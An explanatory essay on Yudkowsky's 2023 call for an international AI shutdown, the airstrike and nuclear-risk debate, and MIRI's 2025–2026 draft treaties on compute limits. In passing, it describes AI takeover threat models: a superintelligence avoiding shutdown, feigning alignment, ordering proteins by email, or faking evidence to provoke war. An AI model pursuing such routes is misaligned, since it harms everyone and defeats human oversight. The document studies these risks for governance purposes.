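# Yudkowsky's "we live or die as one" case for an international AI shutdown

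## The March 2023 essay and its call for a worldwide shutdown

TIME magazine published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky argued that governments should halt the largest AI projects everywhere, indefinitely, because continuing them would probably kill everyone. He also advised governments to present the ban in their diplomacy as protection from a danger that all countries share, and to refuse to treat AI as a contest that one of them can win.

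Yudkowsky is a decision theorist, someone who studies how a rational agent should choose. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. Since 2001 he has worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. He is one of the more pessimistic people in his field. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times article, reports that when Yudkowsky first met its reporter, he put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5 percent.

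### The six-month pause he would not sign

The essay replied to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, two weeks earlier. A lab produces such a model in a training run, a long computation that sets the model's internal numbers from data. The largest runs produce the most capable models and take place in GPU clusters, large groups of linked specialised chips.

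The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The Future of Life Institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

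Business Insider counted 1,125 early signers of the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, signed on the day Yudkowsky's essay came out, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought the institute had understated the danger and asked for too little, though he respected those who signed and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. The letter focused on AI with "human-competitive" intelligence and listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilisation. Yudkowsky was concerned with what comes after that level, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. He wrote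 that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie, and that a lab might cross one without noticing.

### Why a short pause would not help

Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and the result is, in Yudkowsky's words, "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". He granted that people could in principle build an AI that cares about them, but he denied that anyone knows how. He argued that an ASI that lacked that care could kill people without hating them, because it could use the matter in their bodies, and in everything they depend on, for something else.

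Many readers will stop agreeing at this step, and the essay contains little argument for it. Yudkowsky wrote far more about whether an ASI *could* defeat humanity than about whether it *would*. To show that it could, he offered comparisons (a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15, the 11th century fighting the 21st) and one mechanism. Some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, so a system with only an internet connection could still get physical tools made.

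Part of Yudkowsky's argument relied on two ideas that he and others had developed at length elsewhere. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which goals it might have, so a brilliant AI could have a goal that people would find pointless. Instrumental convergence is the observation that some steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal. Together, these ideas imply that a superintelligent AI with nearly any goal would have reason to take what people need to live. Yudkowsky noted that this doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious, and he treated the possibility of conscious AI as a separate moral concern.

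One reader on LessWrong, the discussion forum that reprinted Yudkowsky's essay, objected that GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3, at least according to OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with the view that capabilities are racing ahead while alignment stands still. Another reader replied that a system can behave well up to some level of power and badly beyond it, or can learn to feign good behaviour. GPT-4 could not settle the disagreement, which was over whether evidence from weak systems applies to strong ones, because no strong systems existed to check.

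Engineers usually learn from failures. When a bridge falls, somebody investigates, and the next bridge is better. If an ASI kills everyone, nobody is left to investigate. Yudkowsky concluded that alignment has to work on the "first really critical try", an extraordinary demand on any science. He added that if the AI field were held even to the standards of an ordinary road bridge, it would have to close tomorrow.

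The strength of this step depends on what "critical" means. Weaker systems may well fail in ways that people survive and study, but this practice will be of little use in the critical attempt unless the lessons transfer. Whether they do is another form of the dispute over GPT-4, so a reader's view of that dispute will largely determine how alarming this step looks.

Yudkowsky also argued that a six-month pause was too short. More than sixty years passed between the first research on AI and the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making ASI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. Six months is only a sixtieth of thirty years. He gave no calculation for "half", which is plainly a judgement, but his conclusion does not depend on it, because the pause would cover only a tenth of the work even if it took five years.

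Yudkowsky also saw no plan that a pause might make workable. OpenAI intended to have future AI systems do the alignment research, which he thought should make any sensible person panic. By his account, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all.

Yudkowsky argued that governments had to step in because no single person or firm could stop AI development. Many researchers expected a catastrophe, he wrote, but kept working because others would go on without them if they quit. Competition between companies made this collective action problem worse. That February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had boasted of making Google "dance" with the new version of the Bing search engine, and Yudkowsky saw the remark as a sign of how far the industry was from taking the problem seriously.

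A reader does not need to share his near-certainty to want a halt. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay made a rough calculation by analogy with flying. Say a safe flight is worth +10 to the passenger and a fatal crash −1000. If *x* is the chance of surviving, the flight is worth taking only when

10*x* − 1000(1 − *x*) > 0,

which works out to a chance of survival above roughly 99 percent. On the same figures, building ASI is a bad bet once the risk of extinction exceeds about 1 percent. The numbers are made up, of course. Counting the loss of all future generations would push the threshold lower, and counting the people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would push it higher. What the sum does bring out is that a fairly modest estimate of the risk can justify waiting. It does not follow that the same estimate justifies everything Yudkowsky wanted governments to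 do while they wait.

### What he asked governments to do

The programme in the TIME essay has six parts:

1. An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions, including for governments and militaries.
2. The closure of all large GPU clusters, and an end to the large training runs already under way.
3. A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which would move down over the years as training algorithms become more efficient.
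4. Tracking of all GPUs sold.
5. Immediate multinational agreements, to keep the prohibited work from moving to another country.
6. Force against violators, up to an airstrike on a datacenter in a country outside the agreement.

The ceiling on computing power would have to fall over time because it is a stand-in for a limit on capability, and researchers find methods that get more capability from the same computation. If a new algorithm got the same result from half the computation, a lab under a fixed ceiling could train a system that would have broken the limit the year before. To hold capability where it was, regulators would have to cut the ceiling in half, and cut it again after the next such improvement. A law with a single fixed number would therefore go out of date. Somebody would have to keep measuring algorithmic progress, including progress that labs have a strong incentive to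 keep quiet about.

Yudkowsky did not say how many chips make a cluster "large" or where the ceiling should start. Later treaty drafts proposed numbers. His demand to close the large clusters is also vague. He described them as the places where companies refine the most powerful AIs, but companies use the same kind of hardware to run finished models for customers. Read literally, this demand would also shut down much of the AI service industry, which the Future of Life Institute had been careful not to ask for.

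Yudkowsky wrote that, with unlimited freedom to write the laws, he might make one exception to the shutdown, for AI systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that they do not learn from internet text and never reach the point of talking or planning. These conditions suggest that he worried less about computation itself than about general systems that know a great deal about people and can act on that knowledge. But violators could use an exception as cover, and inspectors would have to judge a system's purpose as well as its size. He wrote that he would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters even slightly.

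### "We all live or die as one"

In a short passage on diplomacy, Yudkowsky told governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" and to make clear that anyone who talks of arms races is a fool. He wrote that "we all live or die as one" in this matter, which he called "not a policy but a fact of nature". He then ranked nuclear risk below the risk of extinction from AI.

There are two things in those sentences, a claim about the world and a piece of advice, and it helps to take them apart.

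Yudkowsky argues that the danger does not depend on who builds the AI. If nobody can align an ASI, then an American one is as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one, and its builders' good intentions do not help. This is what he meant by calling the technology one that "can have no true owner". Governments can adopt a policy and later revoke it, but on his account they share the danger whether or not they sign anything, just as a pandemic threatens countries whether or not they agree that they are at risk.

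It also explains why Yudkowsky was so dismissive of arms races. An arms race makes sense when the winner gets to keep the weapon, as with missiles, but a country that builds an unaligned ASI first gains nothing and kills its own population along with everyone else's. Race framing, which presents AI as a contest that one country wins and its rivals lose, assumes that the winner will control the ASI, and Yudkowsky said nobody knows how to do that.

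"Fact of nature" is too strong, because the claim is a prediction about what happens under something like present conditions. Yudkowsky stated that condition himself elsewhere in the essay, where he also wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than they are. If one country solved alignment and kept the solution to itself, it would no longer share its rivals' fate. Even before then, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent will see both a shared risk and a prize worth having. All countries fully share one fate only if disaster is close to certain no matter who builds the AI, as Yudkowsky believed it is.

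The advice is to present the ban as protecting every country from the same death. This shared-survival framing follows from the claim but goes further. Yudkowsky was most specific about the case in which the United States moves first. China would then need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage but trying to prevent a technology that would kill everyone in both countries and everywhere else. In the TIME essay, this comes directly after the rule that governments and militaries get no exemption. Following that rule would make the message believable, because if Washington closed its commercial labs while the Pentagon kept training AI models, Beijing could fairly conclude that the talk of common survival was a cover.

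The claim could be true and the advice could still fail, for example because a distrustful government hears only a rival asking it to stop. Conversely, a much smaller risk than Yudkowsky expected might be enough for a treaty, so long as the parties believed they shared it. In a note he posted on Twitter on 31 March, which reprints of the TIME essay include, he wrote that countries that thought large training runs threatened their own populations would act on that belief even if it were mistaken.

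"As one" describes the danger and does not mean that every country must consent. In the same note Yudkowsky said that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible. He had in mind a coalition of nuclear powers that could act even if, for example, Russia refused to join. So the people who live or die together include the citizens of countries that never agreed to the ban and might have it enforced against them.

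He applied the same thought to individual politicians, writing that such a large request could succeed only if policymakers realised that business as usual would kill their own children too. The essay quotes an email from his partner about her daughter Nina losing a tooth, and he described the programme as the kind of change that would give Nina a chance to live.

In the note of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die. He had spent twenty years looking for other options so that the world would not be left with this one. He had earlier argued against people who hoped policy would solve the problem, telling them to practise first on an easier case by trying to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous). When a commenter on LessWrong later described the essay as a milestone in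 MIRI's move from technical research to policy, Yudkowsky answered that he was still no great optimist about policy, but that "there is just nothing else left."

On each of the two days after publication he added clarifications on Twitter, nearly all of them about the use of force.

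## The dispute over airstrikes and nuclear risk

Most of the anger at Yudkowsky's TIME essay was about two sentences. In the first, he wrote that if intelligence agencies report that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he asked governments to state in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

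A person can believe that extinction is worse than nuclear war and still think that no real airstrike would be worth the risk of starting a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky did not propose using a nuclear weapon, though plenty of readers thought he had. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke" countries that would not stop their research. Wil Perkins, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, took him to be calling for "literal nuclear strikes". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.)

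In his note of 31 March on the TIME essay, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the coalition would bomb the datacenter with conventional weapons. The nuclear danger would come from retaliation by the country under attack, and he wanted the coalition to go ahead even if that country threatened to use nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The essay's wording is consistent with this, but a LessWrong user who shared the note thought a reader without this explanation could get the wrong impression more easily than Yudkowsky allowed.

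He also defended his bluntness, arguing that countries should announce well in advance what would make them use force, because both world wars started through a lack of clarity about this. For example, Britain, the United States and China might believe that a large Russian computing cluster could kill everyone, while Russia threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If Russia wrongly expects the others to back down, that misunderstanding causes the war.

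### Weighing a nuclear war against extinction

Unlike extinction, even a very large nuclear war could leave survivors who might rebuild. Yudkowsky put this point badly when a Twitter user asked, within days of publication, how many people could die to stop advanced AI. According to the Taipei Times (August 2023), he answered that enough people had to survive "to form a viable reproductive population", which would preserve a chance of "reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the message.

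A critic concluded in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* that Yudkowsky would let more than eight billion people die for the sake of space travel. That is roughly the most his answer would allow, but the criticism omits his belief that the same people would die anyway if somebody built an ASI. Devin Kalish, commenting in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on Yudkowsky's essay, called the tweet "quite bad" but also pointed out that the ranking depends only on expecting some people to survive a nuclear war and none to survive a misaligned ASI, not on the remark about the stars.

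An invented example shows how the ranking could justify a dangerous act. Suppose that an airstrike adds a 1 percent chance of a war that kills 1 billion people. Its expected cost is

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 deaths.

About 8 billion people are alive, so the strike breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

10,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00125,

or 0.125 percentage points. A strike that brought the chance of extinction down from 10 percent to 9.8 percent would save 16 million lives in expectation, more than it cost.

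This looks like an easy case for bombing, which is a good reason to check what the sum leaves out.

Intelligence about rogue datacenters can be wrong. If half of those reported turn out to be harmless, a strike on a real one has to cut the risk by 0.25 points to make up for a strike on a harmless one. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a hostile AI could get humans to start a nuclear war by faking evidence of hidden clusters, much as false claims about weapons preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

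A ban might also have to last for decades, which could mean repeated strikes. Twenty strikes, each with an independent 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, would together have about an 18 percent chance of starting one.

The 1 percent figure may be much too low. Vice argued that an American strike on a Chinese datacenter, or the reverse, would start a war. A forum user called JWS wrote in the thread on Yudkowsky's essay that China could respond without nuclear weapons, through cyberattacks, disrupted trade or an invasion of Taiwan. A nuclear war would not necessarily end the danger from AI either. A commenter on LessWrong objected to treating it as a reset button, since the survivors could still build an ASI, and they would probably find it harder to cooperate and blame the whole subject of alignment for the war.

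Estimates of AI risk also differ widely. In a 2025 article, the philosopher Émile Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, and Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent. If Ord is right, a government that used Yudkowsky's figure could overestimate the benefit of a strike almost tenfold, and it could not run an experiment to check.

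The calculation leaves out some considerations that favour Yudkowsky. It doesn't count people not yet born. It also assumes that a strike takes place, whereas the purpose of the threat is to stop anyone from building the datacenter. If a government believes the threat, the coalition may never have to carry it out.

### Does a 1 percent risk justify it?

On LessWrong, a commenter who put the risk of doom at about 1 percent wrote that at that level "we mostly all agree Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged", but that at 50 percent or more everyone would join a crusade against thinking machines like the one in the *Dune* novels. Another user disagreed, arguing that 1 percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research.

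Funding research has a much smaller downside than risking a war. The example above shows how the disagreement depends on the total risk. If that risk is 1 percent, an airstrike has to remove an eighth of it to break even. If it is 50 percent, removing one part in 400 is enough. Suppose instead that the target is a nuclear power and the strike has, say, a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills 5 billion people. The strike must then cut the risk by 6.25 percentage points to break even. That is impossible if the total risk is 1 percent. It means removing more than half of the risk if the total is 10 percent, and an eighth of it if the total is 50 percent.

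This helps explain why people who were all frightened of AI could disagree sharply. In the forum's thread on Yudkowsky's essay, the user justsaying, who put the risk below 20 percent, called the plan "absolutely insane" and said bombing Chinese datacenters would be suicidal. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied that even a 15 percent risk should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war. Justsaying then asked how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese datacenter, and how much of the risk from AI the policy would remove. The decision depends on both numbers, but nobody replied to the question.

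A user called titotal raised a related objection in the same thread, granting that extinction may be worse than nuclear war but objecting that Yudkowsky wanted to risk a nuclear war over "mere 'AI training runs'", most of which would presumably kill nobody. RobertM answered that governments already accept small increases in nuclear risk for other goals, and suggested Western aid to Ukraine as an example. The comparison works only if the increase is small, and sending weapons to a country at war with Russia is less direct than bombing a building in Russia. Later that day, justsaying denied that repeatedly bombing China would be a risk on that scale.

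Others mainly doubted that airstrikes would help. One LessWrong commenter accepted that an important enough end could justify the means, but did not believe that bombing clusters abroad would do much for safety. Someone could hold this view whatever their estimate of the risk, even if they shared Yudkowsky's.

### Violence or law enforcement

Many critics said that Yudkowsky was calling for violence. He replied on 30 March, in a note that also appears with the reprinted TIME essay, that all law rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. He wrote that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit such consequences openly, and said he was being frank to help honest opponents argue that the ban was not worth the harm.

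Yudkowsky distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he thinks that laws restricting new housing are wrong and that the state ultimately enforces them with guns, but he does not think this entitles anyone to shoot a city councillor. He conceded that lawful force can be bad and that unlawful force can sometimes be defensible. He argued that people ordinarily use "violence" to mean unlawful force.

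On LessWrong, one user defended Yudkowsky by arguing that treaties with clear limits and known penalties make shooting less likely. Another answered that the proposed target was a country *outside* the agreement, and compared the threat to a robber's demand for money. Several participants noted that part of the dispute was over a word, but the objection about countries outside the agreement was substantive.

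David Mathers made this objection in the forum's thread on Yudkowsky's essay, writing that bombing countries whether or not they have signed "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Daniel Eth suggested in reply that if a country that had never joined the Biological Weapons Convention began flagrantly making such weapons, it would expect the members to respond, possibly with force. Eth also expected them to try diplomacy and then economic sanctions first, and thought that smaller countries might give in once the major powers had agreed.

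The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, fits Yudkowsky's proposal less well. A LessWrong commenter noted that Israel, India and Pakistan never joined it and built their weapons without anyone going to war to stop them. Yudkowsky accepted that most agreements bind only the countries that sign, and he called a declared intention to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

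Osirak shows that a state can bomb a foreign facility without starting a general war. JWS added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Another user, Jason, replied in the thread on Yudkowsky's essay that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia over Ukraine.

Osirak is worse as a legal precedent. A commenter on a copy of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the strike broke international law and that no treaty had authorised it, but thought Israel had made the right decision. Iraq also belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel did not, which is the reverse of what Yudkowsky needs for his argument.

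Yudkowsky's defence depends on the force being lawful. Within a country, people usually know who can make a law. Kalish asked how many countries, with what share of the world's population, would have to agree before they could legitimately threaten the rest. He suggested that NATO alone might have no more authority to threaten China than the mafia would, and he wasn't sure that adding China would give the group authority over Russia. He was broadly sympathetic to Yudkowsky's proposal, but this was the objection he took most seriously. One possible answer, from a LessWrong commenter, was that a strike would be legal if all the great powers backed the treaty and the UN Security Council supervised its use. But Russia has a veto on the Council, so this would not cover the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

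### The wider reaction

Mathers also had a broader worry about how such arguments affect the people who make them. He urged effective altruists to reject naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing something "crazy-sounding" because a quick estimate of its results comes out well. The warning had some force in early 2023, a few months after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist. Mathers also thought that people who rate a danger far higher than most experts do should hesitate before taking extreme action on it, even if they have tried to correct for the disagreement. He granted that Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would hear from other experts too.

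Bensinger agreed that supporting a treaty backed by force gave nobody permission to act on other extreme ideas. Kalish went further and argued that careful consequentialism can support a dangerous commitment. NATO members promise to defend one another because a credible promise makes invasion less likely, even though letting an enemy take one small country would do less harm than a global nuclear war. Whether the same reasoning applies to datacenters depends on how closely a threat against a country outside the AI treaty would resemble NATO's promise.

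Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought Yudkowsky's proposal was the only known sane one for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs. Mowshowitz was less certain of doom. He supported worldwide limits on training runs but did not think they were the only way to survive, and he hoped countries could enforce them with little chance of having to bomb anything. He would have left out the two widely quoted sentences, though this would have made the essay less stark, and he thought at least two of Yudkowsky's later answers to hypothetical questions were wrong and unwise to publish.

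Outside these circles the reaction varied. One LessWrong user reported that people at a leading AI lab mostly thought Yudkowsky had come across as an "unhinged lunatic". A forum user called lilly sent Yudkowsky's essay to four friends with no connection to the field. All four wanted more caution or more safeguards, and two found the writing overwrought. Her summary includes no complaint about the airstrikes. The sample is small, but it suggests that the sentences that dominated Twitter did not stand out to every reader.

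The extinction claim also came up at a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, when the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted the prediction that "literally everyone on earth will die" (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*). The room laughed, according to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports that Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good, and that she laughed and remarked on his delivery.

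### The restatement of April 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the subject three years later, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) distinguishes more precisely between lawful and unlawful force. A well-run state uses force that people can predict and avoid, and that force comes from a few sources with rules anyone can learn. People know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will shoot them. Such laws can still be very unjust, but living under them is different from living among bandits.

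Yudkowsky rejected individual violence against AI companies, mainly because he thought it could not work. A ban has to hold everywhere, since an ASI built in Iceland would kill people in California. If one executive or researcher disappeared, others would carry on, and if a company failed, its rivals would buy its chips. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 percent of the people. Attacks would also reduce public sympathy for the movement. He wanted Altman to have nothing to fear beyond the ordinary force of law, applied to him as to everyone else.

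Some readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* were uneasy that Yudkowsky argued against violence so much on the grounds that it would not work, which seemed to imply that it might be acceptable if it did. One of them noted that he had denied this elsewhere and had pointed to his older essay arguing that, for human beings, the ends do not justify the means. That argument is a firmer basis for rejecting violence because it does not depend on predicting what an attack would achieve.

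As an example of international enforcement, Yudkowsky imagined North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored datacenter. He argued that diplomats should tell its government, "You are terrifying the United States and China", and warn that conventional weapons would destroy the datacenter unless North Korea closed it. He did not expect North Korea to respond with nuclear weapons, because it would know how badly that would end. But he would not abandon an arrangement that protected all life on Earth for fear of a nuclear response.

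This is an easier case than the Russian one of 2023, because North Korea is weak and both superpowers oppose it. Even so, a government that wants to think a threat is empty may do so however plainly the threat is stated. Yudkowsky cited Hitler as having misread Britain's polite warnings over Poland because he did not let diplomats explain them. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* corrected the story, pointing out that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing.

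The states that use force must also be predictable. Another commenter, who lives in Russia, described laws there that practically everyone breaks, so that the authorities can punish whomever they like. A country can avoid an airstrike only if it knows what size of cluster would trigger one, which the TIME essay did not specify, and trusts the coalition to apply the same limit to everybody.

### Threatening outsiders over a shared danger

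In TIME, Yudkowsky's instruction to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests directly follows his sentence about airstrikes. The two are compatible up to a point, because the coalition would object to a kind of datacenter regardless of who owned it, and its members would have given up their own. If Yudkowsky is right about ASI, the strike would also protect the people of the country it hit.

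A government that doubts the danger is unlikely to give in to a threat of airstrikes. The forum writer who worried about faked evidence imagined China ordering the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent. The Americans would suspect a bluff, fear further demands if they gave in, and probably speed up their AI research and hide their datacenters. The writer argued that a treaty with many members faces the same problem if a nuclear power refuses to join or negotiate. The writer also thought it would be wrong to bomb a small country such as Uganda because it wanted a cluster to cure a local disease, even if the coalition offered compensation.

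Yudkowsky's own clarifications refer to national interests. In his note of 31 March, he reasoned about what Britain, the United States and China would judge to be in their own interests. With the shared-survival framing, Yudkowsky is therefore claiming that national interests coincide on this question, not that they disappear. A country that denies this is in conflict with the coalition, even if diplomats call it something else.

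The coalition can make the threat look less like a bid for advantage. The message to North Korea has its best chance of working because Washington and Beijing, which agree on little else, would deliver it together after closing their own large clusters.

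## How the demands became draft treaties, 2025–2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that an ASI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has an accompanying draft treaty, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which contains fifteen articles with commentary and supplies many of the numbers missing from the TIME essay. Its drafters cautioned that they were not policymakers, did not know international law well and had guessed many of the numbers.

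In November 2025, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which works on how governments could control AI, published a separate text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the book's articles but gives the power to different people. MIRI's shorter, plain-language *Summary* came out in May 2026.

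### Who would run the ban

Under the book's treaty, a new International Superintelligence Agency would run the ban. A council of 15 would make most decisions by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and a conference of all member countries would elect the other ten. Russia would have a seat but not the veto it has at the UN.

The November agreement starts with a two-member council, the United States and China, and both must consent to any decision. A technical body can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but either country can overrule it. Other countries can join the agreement without getting a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues reasoned that no ban would work without these two countries, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

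The two councils would handle inspections differently. A country that suspects a secret data centre abroad could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at 24 hours' notice. Under the book's treaty, eight of 15 votes would be enough to order one. The US–China agreement requires both governments to approve, so on a literal reading either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

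### From the 2023 list to the articles

Both drafts turn the moratorium into a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and accept monitoring, but could do smaller runs freely. Under the book's treaty, a reported run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The US–China agreement would instead require inspectors from both countries to be on site and approve the run in writing.

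The ceiling is very low. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest legal training run would be less than a tenth that size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk only if its training took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶.

Post-training, the further training of a finished model, has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Both drafts apply this ceiling to any training of a model that existed before the ban. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anybody could download many of them. Scher and colleagues saw no way to stop people from using these models, but thought governments could prevent large modifications.

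MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the team chose its numbers. The team would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can measure that until after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation an ASI requires either. MIRI compared setting a threshold to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concluded that the driver should brake hard. It also admitted that a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a gamble, since even this much computation might be enough to build an ASI.

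Yudkowsky had asked governments to close all large GPU clusters, but the drafts are milder. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be at a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move into them and their owners would use the chips remotely. Companies could keep running existing models for customers. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

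Slow connections between groups of chips would cripple a large training run but barely affect ordinary use. In training, the groups constantly send each other updates to the model, while chips that only answer users' questions have much less to exchange. To tell training from ordinary use, inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, described research on these methods as early-stage and wondered whether slow connections would still work if people got better at training across scattered sites.

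Letting companies run existing models is safe only if those models cannot do much AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much of it. AI has advanced a good deal since, and if that is no longer true, inspectors would have to watch what people ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive.

The demand to track all GPUs sold became an article on the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. In the talk, Scher estimated that about three factories make all the main processors, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Existing chips are harder to find; Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

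Yudkowsky's tentative exception for biology became a power to exempt medical AI, self-driving cars and safety tests, even when they exceed the ceiling. His refusal to exempt governments and militaries survives, but under the US–China agreement, sensitive sites such as military data centres could have lighter inspections with less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues conceded that countries might see this as unfair.

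### What 16 chips can do

An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second in a standard number format, so 16 of them perform

16 × 990 × 10¹² = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At full use they would reach the ceiling in

10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or about two years. No real training run keeps its chips fully busy. At 40 percent use it would take five years. But Scher and colleagues also arrived at two years by assuming 50 percent use and a coarser number format that doubles the chips' speed, so two years is within reach of a well-run cluster.

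The same 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so somebody with $500,000 of undeclared hardware could break the post-training rule. The limit on chips protects the main FLOP ceiling far better than the lower ones.

Scher and colleagues proposed that governments register the largest clusters first:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
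|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, governments would find the chips at about the time their owners could first exceed the ceiling, leaving almost no margin for delay. That timeline is also slower than the one in Article V of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate everything above 16 chips. MIRI conceded that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. The earlier draft in Scher's talk had set the limit at eight.

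One LessWrong commenter thought a limit of 16 chips was too strict and suggested about 64. The commenter argued that the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 chips almost 2,000 years, without causing a catastrophe. One of the agreement's authors replied that they disagreed mainly about the ceiling, because the team wanted to keep training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, not just below the current frontier. Another user worried that the limit might not be strict enough. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for an ASI, a single H100 could do that in little more than a day, and no limit on clusters would help.

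### Restricting research

In 2023 Yudkowsky dealt with better algorithms by lowering the ceiling over time. The drafts allow this too, but they also restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a hundredth as much after

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

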